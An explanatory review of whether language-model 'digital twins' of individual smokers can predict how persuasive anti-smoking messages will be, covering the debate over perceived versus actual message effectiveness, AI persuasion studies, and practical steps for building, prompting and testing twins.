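# Predicting how persuasive a message will be with AI digital twins of its audience, and the risk of misuse

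## What a digital twin of an audience is meant to predict

To make a digital twin for persuasion research, researchers give a language model (a program that produces text in reply to written instructions) data about one real person and ask it to respond as that person would. They can then test a message on twins of many people in its audience to forecast how the audience will receive it before anyone sends it. The idea appeals most to people with many candidate messages and little time to test them, such as health agencies, advertisers and political campaigns.

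A team based at Johns Hopkins University wanted to know which of its 124 short messages would help young adults who wanted to stop smoking, and whom each message would help. The team planned to send the messages through a phone app at moments when the urge to smoke was likely to be strong. Some messages recommend distractions, such as doing a mental puzzle or making a shopping list. Others ask the smoker to notice the urge, accept it and see whether it passes. The team paid for an online panel of 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, each of whom rated ten messages picked at random. *Smoking cessation message testing to inform app-based interventions for young adults* (Hamoud, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) reported the ratings, and *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) later used the same ratings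 to test how well language models could have predicted them.

The panel's averages show why predicting whom a message will suit is the hard part. When smokers rated how far the messages would help them cope with an urge, distraction messages averaged 3.62 out of 5 and acceptance messages 3.60. The difference between men and women was much larger, with men giving distraction messages 3.87 for coping and women 3.31. But that gap doesn't show which message to send, because if men rate everything higher, the same message may well suit both men and women best. Hamoud and colleagues found only a few cases in which the kind of smoker changed which kind of message scored better (participants from sexual or gender minorities, for instance, gave distraction messages lower ratings for coping). Their comparison covers two broad types of message, so smokers could still differ in which of the 124 individual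 messages they prefer. A twin is worth building if it can predict which messages a particular smoker would rate highest, which is much harder than predicting that she gives high ratings in general.

### Ratings, effects and simulated people

*Perceived message effectiveness*, or PME, is how persuasive, helpful or convincing people say a message is. The Hopkins panel, for example, rated how helpful messages were for coping and quitting, from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) used a nine-item scale with statements such as "The message is convincing".

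*Actual message effectiveness* is the change in belief, attitude, intention or behaviour that a message causes. Measuring it requires a comparison group because people also change for other reasons. An urge to smoke, for example, often fades without any message. Researchers express the result as a *treatment effect*, the difference in average outcome between people randomly assigned to see the message and those assigned to see something else. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) report a typical effect in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Americans who read an AI-written argument for banning smoking in public places were 3.62 points more favourable to the ban, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing.

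A message can have one kind of effectiveness without the other, though researchers dispute how often this happens. Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-written messages about lesser-known harms of smoking on 480 smokers, some of whom instead read an essay on how tobacco grows. The antismoking messages got higher PME than the essay, which was an easy comparison, and raised people's estimates of their own risk, but they did not produce significantly stronger intentions to quit.

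A *persona* is a profile, often only demographic, that describes a type of person, such as a woman of 24 who smokes daily and left education after high school. Many women fit that description, and it doesn't show how their tastes differ. A *digital twin* describes one particular person. Han and colleagues gave the model a participant's survey answers about background, smoking habits and motivation to quit, along with the participant's *rating history*, meaning the ratings they had already given to seven other messages. The field uses these terms loosely, and Han and colleagues count persona prompting as part of the digital-twin approach. The distinction is useful because a rating history gives the model direct evidence of what someone likes, whereas with only a demographic profile the model must infer this from the person's group.

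A *simulated audience* is a set of twins or personas whose answers stand in for those of a group. It could consist of 301 twins, one for each member of the Hopkins panel, or of several hundred personas whose demographic proportions match the national census.

### How teams pretest messages

Testing usually starts with focus groups or individual interviews, where a team listens for what a few members of the intended audience find confusing or preachy. Jankowski described such testing in 2026 for messages about smoking and vaping aimed at young adults. Twelve people took part in online focus groups to develop the messages, 13 were interviewed about the messages' themes, and 286 then filled in a survey that measured PME and reactance, the irritation people feel when a message pushes them.

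Twenty-five participants cost little, but recruiting them, analyzing what they said, rewriting the messages, and often repeating the process takes time. Han and colleagues note that such work, including surveys, adds considerable lead-in time to a study. Conversations with a dozen people can reveal the reasons for their reactions, such as that a message sounds like a lecture, but a group that small can't rank 124 messages.

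Teams use a rating panel to screen messages before a trial. The literature that Hamoud and colleagues followed recommends about 25 ratings per message to balance accuracy and expense, so the cost grows with the number of messages. They collected 3,010 ratings, just over 24 per message. They used the results only to drop the 34 messages with the lowest average helpfulness scores, and took the other 90 into a trial. They openly state the assumption behind this step, that a message people rate badly is unlikely to work. The step doesn't require that a message people rate well is likely to work.

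The trial shows how much time and money it takes to measure messages' effects rather than just collect ratings of them. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *App-Based Smoking Urge Reduction Intervention for Young Adults*, planned for 160 smokers, each taking part for 44 days and earning up to US$228, so payments to participants alone could reach about $36,000. For the first 14 days, all participants report on their smoking, which shows the researchers where and when each person tends to smoke. Over the next 30 days, half of the participants get up to three messages a day as they enter one of those places. Each time, the app randomly selects a distraction message, an acceptance message or a bland thank-you for completing the survey, and within 15 minutes the participant again rates their urge to smoke. The other half get surveys but no messages, so that the team can compare cigarettes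 per day between the groups for up to six months. By June 2025, the team had enrolled 58 people.

Even this design sends each message too few times to rank single messages. Sending 80 people three messages a day for 30 days gives 7,200 occasions, two thirds of which carry a real message. That is about 53 deliveries for each of the 90 messages, before allowing for missed surveys. The design is enough to tell whether distraction or acceptance works better against an urge, which is what Thrul and colleagues set out to learn.

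Survey experiments, in which people read a message on a screen and answer questions straight away, are far quicker, but they need many participants. In their first experiment, Bai and colleagues had roughly 300 people in each of four groups, which gave them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 2.85 points on the 0–100 scale. Testing 124 messages separately to that standard would take about 37,000 people, plus a comparison group. Ranking the messages against one another would take even more, since two decent messages usually differ less from each other than either does from an unrelated text, such as one about skiing. Researchers can get more out of a sample by giving each person several messages on different subjects. In the persuasion experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), each of 7,996 readers got five paragraphs, one of them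 an off-topic piece for comparison, about something like coral reefs or lighthouses. This reduces the number of people needed, but not by an order of magnitude.

### Why choosing has become the harder step

Until recently, messages were scarce. Schmälzle and Wilcox (2022), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health Message Generation*, described message writing as the bottleneck for social media campaigns, which need a constant supply of new posts. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for about an hour on 11,311 tweets about folic acid, a vitamin that helps prevent certain birth defects. They then generated 1,000 new tweets, drew 60 at random, and had an editor choose 30, rejecting any that copied the originals or contained false or problematic advice. A group of 129 students rated these about as highly for clarity and quality as 30 tweets written by people.

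Karinshak and co-workers later used GPT-3 to write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. In their experiment, as summarised by Chang and colleagues, people rated these messages above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when they didn't know the source, but preferred the official ones when they did. Both studies are now dated, and they measured what people thought of the messages, not whether anyone took folic acid or got vaccinated.

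Generating a thousand drafts now costs almost nothing, but rating them at the usual standard of 25 ratings per message and ten messages per rater would take 2,500 people, about eight times the Hopkins panel. It is also unclear whether people can pick out the most persuasive drafts by reading them. Bai and colleagues had people each read five AI drafts and choose the one they thought most likely to persuade. Across two experiments, the chosen messages moved readers 0.94 points further than unselected ones, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.88. The experiments were too small to settle whether this selection helps, but a one-point gain would be proportionally large, since the unselected drafts moved readers by only two to four points.

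Those two to four points are roughly what a single AI-written message achieves. Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Besides the 3.62-point effect on support for a smoking ban, they found effects of 1.81 points for a ban on assault weapons and 3.15 points across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave. All three effects were statistically significant and were measured right after participants read the message. Messages by ordinary people competing for a $100 bonus did about as well, with effects of 3.36 points on smoking and 2.35 on weapons. In the second experiment, about 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

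*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) also found that AI was about as persuasive as people. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including two of the three experiments just described. Each result was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On an attitude scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a value of 0.02 would be half a point in favour of the AI, and the data are compatible with a slight advantage for either side.

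These studies compare AI with human persuaders, so a *g* near zero means that the two did about equally well, not that AI text has no effect. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tried to explain this variation by model, topic and format. In a combined analysis, AI was less persuasive relative to humans in one-off messages than in conversations. But with 12 results and five coefficients to estimate, that analysis could easily overfit, as they acknowledge. Two of the 12 results, both from one study, compare PME because the study measured nothing closer to persuasion.

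A newer estimate looks more favourable to AI. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that carries out a meta-analysis from search to statistics. Given nearly the same question, the system returned a *g* of 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) from eight studies. However, the question allowed comparisons with any message not written by a language model, including irrelevant text, which is much easier to beat than a human advocate. The system also mistakenly included a study of which messages people prefer, not which ones persuade them. The older estimate is the better guide to how the models of its time compare with human writers. Its search ended in May 2025, and the newest model in it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

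Since then, AI has become more persuasive than people in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations in which leading models or human persuaders argued for an assigned position, in most cases on UK policy. The models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points on a 0–100 scale and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Coaching the debaters with the help of the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but the AI tied with the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once.

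A text to a smoker is one-way and only a few dozen words long, so it leaves little room for the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to the quantity of information. A tie with champion debaters is still a high standard, but it came from a dialogue, in which the AI could answer objections. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, thinks these results probably don't carry over to ordinary life yet, and stresses how poorly anyone can measure AIs' current persuasive ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of such persuasion outside studies and found none.

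If AI drafts persuade about as well as human ones on average, a campaign that switches to AI can produce messages faster and in greater volume, but they won't be much more persuasive. To gain more than that, the campaign has to find the drafts that do better than average, or better for a particular reader. A simulated audience is meant to identify those drafts without the need to recruit 2,500 raters.

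Whether a digital twin can predict how persuasive a message will be depends on whether it predicts the rating its person would give each message, and whether those ratings predict persuasion. They might not, since a smoker may praise an anti-smoking message and still light up. A forecast of which words will move a given person could help someone through a craving, but others could find it just as useful for *manipulation*, which is influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons.

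## What ratings of a message say about its real effect

Researchers who study health campaigns have argued for almost twenty years about whether perceived message effectiveness (PME) can pick out the more effective message. Some of the disagreement comes from how they ask for ratings, but more comes from confusing comparisons between people with comparisons between messages.

### Two ways of asking

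Some rating questions are about the message itself. In *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, Baig, Noar and colleagues (2021) asked smokers whether a message was convincing, informative or worth remembering, and they call the answers *message perceptions*. They use *effects perceptions* for answers about the message's influence on the person rating it, such as agreement that "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke".

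Chang and colleagues' item, "The message is convincing", measures a message perception. The Hopkins panel's question about how much a message would help with an urge is closer to an effects perception, because it refers to something the smoker is trying to do. Many scales mix the two. In *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, Jongenelis and colleagues (2023) ask drinkers both whether a message "is easy to understand" and whether it "motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink".

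People tend to rate a message's overall impact and its particular attributes similarly. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, could distinguish the two kinds of judgement but thought both might reflect a single underlying opinion. Baig and colleagues found a correlation of .82 between the two kinds, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Baig and colleagues tested which kind of rating is more informative, using data from 703 smokers in a three-week trial in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each week, some smokers got a new warning on the side of their cigarette packs, such as "Cigarette smoke contains formaldehyde. This causes throat cancer". The others got requests not to drop cigarette ends. At the last visit, everyone rated the labels on both scales and reported any attempts to quit. The team then put both scales into one statistical model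 to estimate what each adds once the other is known. Smokers with higher effects perceptions had stronger intentions to quit, went without cigarettes more often and were more likely to have tried quitting. Message perceptions were mainly associated with having noticed the labels. They were also associated with fewer quit attempts, though Baig and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact of comparing two scales that overlap so much.

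This is weaker support for effects perceptions than it looks. The smokers answered everything on the same day, so someone who had tried to quit that week might have credited the label for it. The scale also nearly measures the outcome itself, since being discouraged from wanting to smoke is close to intending to stop. The results were similar when the team analysed the two groups separately, although some associations were no longer significant in the smaller samples. Even among smokers whose packs carried only a message against littering, those who said the label put them off smoking tended to report more quitting. The litter message is unlikely to have caused that, and it is more likely that smokers who were already trying to quit agreed more readily with any statement against smoking.

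A later trial followed viewers for weeks after they first rated the messages. In 2021, researchers recruited 1,514 American adolescents who were open to vaping and randomly assigned them to watch either advertisements from The Real Cost, a US government prevention campaign, or plain videos with neutral facts about vaping. They watched the same three videos in each of three weeks, and a week later reported again how open they were to vaping. Those who rated the videos higher at the first visit were less open to vaping over the whole period, and the link was about twice as strong for effects perceptions as for message perceptions (standardised coefficients of −.38 and −.17). The researchers adjusted for age, gender and similar characteristics, but not for how open to vaping each adolescent was before watching, so part of the link could again reflect that initial openness.

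Effects perceptions are therefore the better choice for anyone who has to rely on ratings. They are also easy to collect, since in research on prevention advertisements for young people a single question did about as well as three.

### The 58% result

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) averaged 40 estimates of the correlation between perceived message effectiveness (PME) and attitude in their meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. The average was .41 after they corrected for measurement error, which raises the correlation to what they would expect if both scales were perfectly reliable. They concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns, especially where actual effectiveness is hard to measure.

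In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested ratings the way campaigns use them. He gathered 35 studies that had measured both the PME and the actual effectiveness of at least two messages, which gave 151 pairs of messages. The message with the higher average rating also had the larger effect in 58% of the pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. O'Keefe also ranked the messages within each study by rating and by effect, and the average correlation between the two rankings was −.05, which is practically zero.

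The 58% is imprecise. Even if all 151 pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 66%, and pairs from the same study are not fully independent. So ratings might be no better than chance, or they might be right about two times in three.

Part of the difficulty is that messages on the same subject usually differ little in their effects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The choice typically had a correlation of about .10 with the outcome, equivalent to a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. With a difference that small, a trial comparing two messages often picks the wrong one. A trial with 50 readers per message would put the better one ahead about 84% of the time,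 and only 69% of the time if the true difference were half as large. Even perfect ratings would therefore disagree with the trial in many pairs. Under these assumptions, ratings that agreed with the trial 58% of the time would pick the better message in roughly 62% to 71% of pairs, so a campaign relying on them would still make many mistakes.

Other ways of guessing have similar records. In one comparison, copy testing (the advertising industry's name for pretesting) identified the better of two advertisements 57% of the time and expert judgement 55%, where "better" meant that more people remembered the advertisement the next day. Political experience doesn't seem to help either. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes research by Broockman, Caballero and Easton on 172 messages that campaigners had used for or against 21 issues.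 Professionals predicted which messages persuade no better than ordinary people did.

Three commentaries on O'Keefe's review appeared in the same journal. Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed out that the questions researchers had treated as PME varied widely. This is a fair complaint, since we can learn little about a good scale from a pooled figure if many of the studies used poor ones. It is a reason to repeat the comparison with effects perceptions alone, though they may not do better. Davis and Duke argued that the success of real public health campaigns supports using PME to plan them. But a campaign can succeed even if its planners rejected better advertisements. Cappella defended PME as a reliable, valid and efficient measure. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* takes a similar view, and sets out a testing protocol based on PME and on ratings of how strong an argument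 seems.

O'Keefe's main answer is that the correlations cited in favour of PME show only that people who rate a message highly tend to be more persuaded than people who rate it poorly. A campaign needs to know whether messages with higher ratings are more persuasive than messages with lower ones. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (O'Keefe, 2024) lists recent papers that confuse these two claims. Among them, Jongenelis and colleagues recommend their alcohol scale for developing messages because drinkers who gave higher ratings also did more to protect themselves, and Simchon and colleagues used ratings of persuasiveness to evaluate political messages. O'Keefe has since acknowledged making the same error in a 2018 review, in a passage on what correlations can show.

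### Why people can agree with a rating that ranks messages wrongly

An invented example shows how this can happen. Eight smokers are paired so that the two in each pair are equally ready to quit. One reads message A and the other reads message B. Each smoker rates their message from 1 to 5 and then their intention to quit from 0 to 10.

| Readiness before reading | A: rating | A: intention | B: rating | B: intention |
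|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to keep smoking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsure | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Thinking about quitting | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| About to quit | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **4** | **2.5** | **5** |

Across the eight smokers, the correlation between rating and intention to quit is .80, because those who are readier to quit give higher ratings and also state stronger intentions. But message A has the higher average rating and message B leaves people with stronger intentions, so a team that relied on the correlation and chose the higher-rated message would send the less effective one.

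Epidemiologists call this mistake the *atomistic fallacy*, which means drawing conclusions about groups (here, the readers of each message) from a relationship between individuals. O'Keefe stresses that the two correlations can differ but do not have to. Messages with higher ratings may well persuade better, but we can only tell by comparing messages.

The longitudinal studies of tobacco messages have the same limitation. A meta-analysis of six of them found that PME predicted later intentions to quit (r = .26) and later quitting behaviour (r = .20). This is better evidence than a single-day survey because the ratings came before the behaviour. But the studies still compare people with one another, and the correlations could have been the same if none of the messages had any effect.

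Direct evidence also shows that ratings depend heavily on who gives them. The University of North Carolina team that developed the three-item scale of effects perceptions tested it on three samples with a total of 3,560 adults and adolescents, who rated two or six messages about chemicals in cigarette smoke. In the team's statistical model, about 82% of the variation in answers came from a general tendency that each person showed across all the messages. Only 5% to 11% came from a person's reaction to a particular message. The messages were very similar, so a more varied set might have divided opinion more. But with ratings like these, a twin could look accurate after learning little more than how highly its person tends to rate messages.

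The evidence that best answers O'Keefe comes from Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz (2013), in *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements*. They showed each of 1,139 smokers four antismoking advertisements drawn at random from a set of 100. To predict a smoker's intention to quit, they used the advertisements' average ratings instead of the smoker's own. Because the advertisements were assigned at random, smokers who saw well-rated ones should have been no readier to quit beforehand than the others. The average ratings did predict intentions. In a summary of this work, Bigsby, Seitz and Cappella add that messages can influence intentions beyond what people's earlier desire to change would explain.

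As O'Keefe objects, each smoker saw four advertisements before answering, so nobody can tell how well any one of them worked. This prevents a ranking of single advertisements, but because they were drawn at random, the study can still test whether better-rated ones do better on average. It measured what smokers intended, not whether they quit.

### Reverse causation and the wrong raters

A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an antismoking message convincing because she agrees with it, while a committed smoker may dismiss it as stupid. If the first smoker quits and the second doesn't, their ratings will have predicted the outcome even if the message changed nothing. O'Keefe suggests that this explains much of the correlation between PME and behaviour. This fits the findings that smokers who want to quit, or have tried before, rate antismoking messages more highly than other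 smokers do, and that people who have had the HPV vaccine give higher ratings to messages that recommend it.

Ratings might then be more useful for finding receptive people than for finding good messages. For example, a health agency could use them to decide which smokers to contact first.

Other studies have used statistics to test whether favourable ratings lead to persuasion or the reverse. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, analysed five data sets of between 119 and 237 people and concluded each time that judging a message favourably leads to persuasion, and not the reverse. But four of the five were not experiments, and a model that compares two directions of cause can't rule out a third factor, such as readiness, behind both. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted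 beliefs*, followed 1,128 young people over five rounds of surveys during a national tobacco campaign. Higher ratings predicted later beliefs in line with the campaign, and those beliefs also predicted later ratings. It seems most plausible that ratings and beliefs influence each other, in which case a correlation between them overstates the messages' effect.

In the vaping trial, effects perceptions statistically accounted for the whole difference in openness to vaping between the two groups, and message perceptions accounted for 17% of it. But the researchers were unsure whether the ratings were a step in persuasion or just a sign that an advertisement had good arguments, pictures and production. Either way, someone could use ratings to choose messages, as long as the messages that worked better were rated higher.

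Ratings can also mislead when the raters are outside the target audience or are judging the effect on someone else. In *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness*, Dillard and Ha (2016) asked 195 people about messages recommending colorectal cancer screening, which were meant for people aged 50 and over. Younger participants gave lower ratings. Ratings were lowest for the effect on oneself, higher for the effect on people over 50, and highest for the effect on people in general. Outsiders can also rate messages higher than the target audience does, as non-smokers did with antismoking messages in several studies.

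A bias that shifts all the ratings equally leaves the order of the messages unchanged, but it can make a cutoff such as "drop everything below 3 out of 5" misleading. If outsiders prefer different messages than the intended audience does, the order will be wrong as well. The safest practice is to recruit raters from the intended audience and ask how the message affects them. For the same reason, a twin should represent someone in that audience and answer about that person, rather than guess how persuasive the message would be to people in general.

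### When ratings are enough

Ratings are most defensible for discarding weak messages. The North Carolina scale was most reliable at low to moderate levels of perceived message effectiveness (PME). It could not separate people's reactions at high levels, because at least 55% of people in every sample chose "strongly agree" on each item, whichever message they were rating. A scale like that can identify a weak message but is little help in choosing the best of several good ones.

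The vaping trial shows the same contrast. Effects perceptions were 0.89 standard deviations higher for The Real Cost advertisements than for the plain videos, and the advertisements reduced openness to vaping by 0.17 standard deviations. The ratings correctly separated the advertisements from neutral information, although the gap in ratings was about five times the gap in effect. Some of the advertisements were about damage to health and others were about addiction. The health advertisements were rated 0.21 standard deviations higher, but openness to vaping differed by only 0.05, which was not significant. That difference was in the direction expected from the ratings, but a campaign choosing between the two kinds would have had little reason to be confident in its choice.

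Hamoud and colleagues therefore used ratings sensibly when they dropped only the lowest-rated messages before their trial. Baig and colleagues recommend much the same. They write that a message needs adequate effects perceptions to change behaviour, though high ones do not guarantee that it will. The first claim goes beyond their evidence, which compares smokers rather than messages. A message that people dislike could still influence them, so screening by ratings will probably lose some good messages. Most teams can accept that when they have far more drafts than they can test. Ratings are also the right measure when the aim is to learn whether people understand a message, believe it or feel lectured by it.

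It takes a randomised test to choose the best of several competent messages, to estimate how far a message will move people, or to show that a message tailored to someone works better on that person than a general one. Each answer depends on a difference between messages, and ratings might differ in the opposite direction. Ratings predicted by a digital twin are even weaker evidence, because the twin adds its own errors to those of the rating.

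A randomised test doesn't have to wait months to see who quits. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared outcomes within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The differences in effectiveness were very similar whether researchers had measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A team can therefore randomly assign people to read different messages, ask about their attitudes or intentions straight afterwards, and reasonably expect the message that does better on those measures to do better on behaviour too. This is more trustworthy than a rating because it compares what people think after reading different messages and doesn't depend on their opinion of the message. For a team with more than a hundred drafts, the practical approach is to use ratings to remove the weakest and run a randomised test on the few that remain.

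## Building a twin and asking it for a rating

To build a twin, researchers collect data on a person, turn the data into text and add the person's rating history. They then ask the model to rate a new message, and average the ratings over repeated answers or over many twins. This takes little programming, but small choices in these steps change the predictions, and some mistakes make a twin look much more accurate than it is.

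Maya, an invented smoker, is 24, smokes eight cigarettes a day, lives with another smoker and hopes to quit within a month. Like the members of the Hopkins panel, she has rated ten short messages, five about distraction and five about acceptance, for how much each would help her cope with an urge to smoke. The researchers want to check whether a twin could have predicted her rating of this one: "When a craving hits, pour a glass of water, drink it slowly and count the sips."

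### What to collect

Survey companies already hold people's age, sex, education and income, so a demographic profile costs almost nothing, but it predicts very little about the individual. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared such profiles with much richer data from 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked about their life story and their views on society and made up its own follow-up questions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5, in the 2026 revision of the study) some of this material and had it predict survey answers withheld from it.

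With demographics alone, the model got 60.4% of the answers right, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer. A short self-description written by the participant did no better than demographics. Accuracy rose to 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the participant's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both. For comparison, participants who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

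Interviews helped most with questions about background, work and religion, and survey answers helped most with attitudes. But interviews are expensive, and Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. A two-hour interview may be longer than necessary, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. That doesn't quite show that a 25-minute interview would be enough, because random excerpts from a long conversation still touch on most of its topics.

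A long questionnaire is cheaper. For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three sittings, then answered 88 of those questions again in a fourth. Each person spent about 2.4 hours and earned $37. The questions cover personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Anyone can download the answers, so researchers can practise building twins without recruiting participants.

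Toubia and colleagues found that their twins reached 71.7% accuracy on withheld questions, compared with 81.7% for people answering the same questions twice. They describe this as about 88% of the human benchmark, which overstates the twins' performance. Their measure gives partial credit for near misses, so random guessing scores 59.2%. The twins improved on random guessing by a little over half as much as people did.

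Some teams won't need to collect new data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds twins from existing socio-economic panel surveys, which record people's jobs, families, household equipment and use of time.

Whatever the source, a model may answer as a typical person with that profile would, rather than as the individual would. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the models' answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the average answer expected from someone with the same profile, but only at 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answers. More data about a person helps only if it is relevant to the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using existing survey data on the same or a similar question to choose attributes. Asking a language model which attributes matter worked no better.

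For a twin that rates messages, the most relevant data are the person's ratings of other messages. Han and colleagues gave their models 23 facts about each smoker, but the predictions hardly agreed with the real ratings beyond chance until the researchers added the smoker's rating history. One past rating gave about the same accuracy as seven, which is convenient for an app designed to ask new users as little as possible. But one rating can't show whether a smoker prefers distraction to acceptance, so the twin may be learning mostly how highly she tends to rate messages.

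### Writing the prompt

A *prompt* is the text the model receives. Maya's prompt starts with her profile, written as a list of facts. It then lists seven of the messages she rated, each with her rating. She gave the four distraction messages 4, 5, 4 and 4 out of 5, and the three acceptance messages 2, 2 and 3. The prompt ends with the new message and an instruction to predict her rating. The researchers withhold her ratings of the other three messages, including the one about the glass of water.

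Researchers may gain little from refining the format of the profile. Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen combinations of model and format, and all of them scored between 68% and 72%. Plain text did about as well as structured data, and telling the model to reason before answering didn't help. Replacing the full answers with a summary lowered the score by three or four points, a modest loss for a much shorter prompt. The full answers in this dataset run to about 128,000 characters per person, according to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025).

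Writing ratings as words is safer than writing them as bare numbers. On the Hopkins scale, 2 means "somewhat helpful", which sounds mildly positive even though it is the second-lowest option. A model given only "2 out of 5" could easily treat it as a complaint. Han and colleagues therefore used the worded labels and converted them to numbers afterwards.

The twin should also be given the same material the person saw. The Hopkins messages came with photographs, but Han and colleagues predicted only the ratings of the text, partly because the models of the time handled images less well. The photograph may still have affected how a smoker rated the words. In a study of product ideas described below, the model performed slightly worse when given a written description instead of the original slide.

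### Keeping the answer out

A test of a twin is invalid if the model has access to the answer, most obviously because a held-out rating was included in the prompt by mistake. Han and colleagues guarded against this by having a program assemble each prompt from message identification numbers, so that a held-out message could not appear in the history.

Less obvious leaks come from data that nearly contain the answer. Maya also rated the wording of the glass-of-water message. People who like a message's wording tend to find the message helpful too, so that rating has to stay out of the prompt as well. Similarly, when Park and colleagues predicted a personality trait, they removed every question about that trait from the model's input. They also screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions.

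The answers may also have been in a model's training data. The Hopkins team has put its message data online, where the developers of later models could have collected them. Surveys and questionnaires are a greater worry because other websites often reprint them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions accurately and understood how the answers were scored.

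*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models predict groups' answers, plays down the problem of models remembering data they have seen. It argues that a model that had read thousands of individual responses would still have to add up a particular subgroup's answers, and that even the best models scored only 60 out of 100 on the data they were most likely to have seen. Memory could still improve the predictions without making them perfect.

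*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) found that simulated respondents predicted survey results for three demographic groups no better than the national figures did. The models had refused to recite published survey tables, but they could still have drawn on remembered figures. Doudkin, who works for a company called Minds AI Labs, therefore calculated unpublished results for the three groups and used those for the test.

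Contamination casts more doubt on a twin's successes than on its failures, because memory should push a model towards the right answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) suggests using models whose training data can be inspected, or studying only things that happened after training ended. The second option is easy for a team that tests messages, because it can write new messages and collect ratings of them after the model's release. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for voting by including the 2025 German election, which most of its models predated.

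### Prompting or further training

So far the model has stayed the same, and all the information about Maya has been in the prompt. The alternative is *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on examples of how people answered. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million responses by 400,491 people in 210 experiments. They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. The models had only demographic information about each participant, so these were personas, not twins.

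Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the recorded answers, improved the overall distribution of predictions but made individual predictions worse. For Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, the distance between the predicted and real distributions fell from 0.205 to 0.151. Before fine-tuning, the model did no better than assuming that every answer is equally common (0.203), and sampling error alone would give a distance of about 0.125. Its accuracy for individuals, again with partial credit for near misses, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

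Minimizing the average error conflicts with matching the distribution of ratings. Suppose that half of all smokers with a certain profile rate a message 3, a quarter rate it 2 and a quarter rate it 4. A model that predicts 3 for everyone is wrong by half a point on average, but its predictions don't show the spread in the real ratings. If the model instead draws its predictions at random in the right proportions, it matches the distribution, but its average error rises to three quarters of a point.

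Kolluri and colleagues also tried *preference tuning*, in which the model sees a person's real answer next to a different answer and learns to favour the real one. This raised individual accuracy slightly, to 74.0%, but improved the distribution less. Preference tuning is therefore better suited to choosing a message for Maya, and ordinary training to estimating how many smokers will dislike a message.

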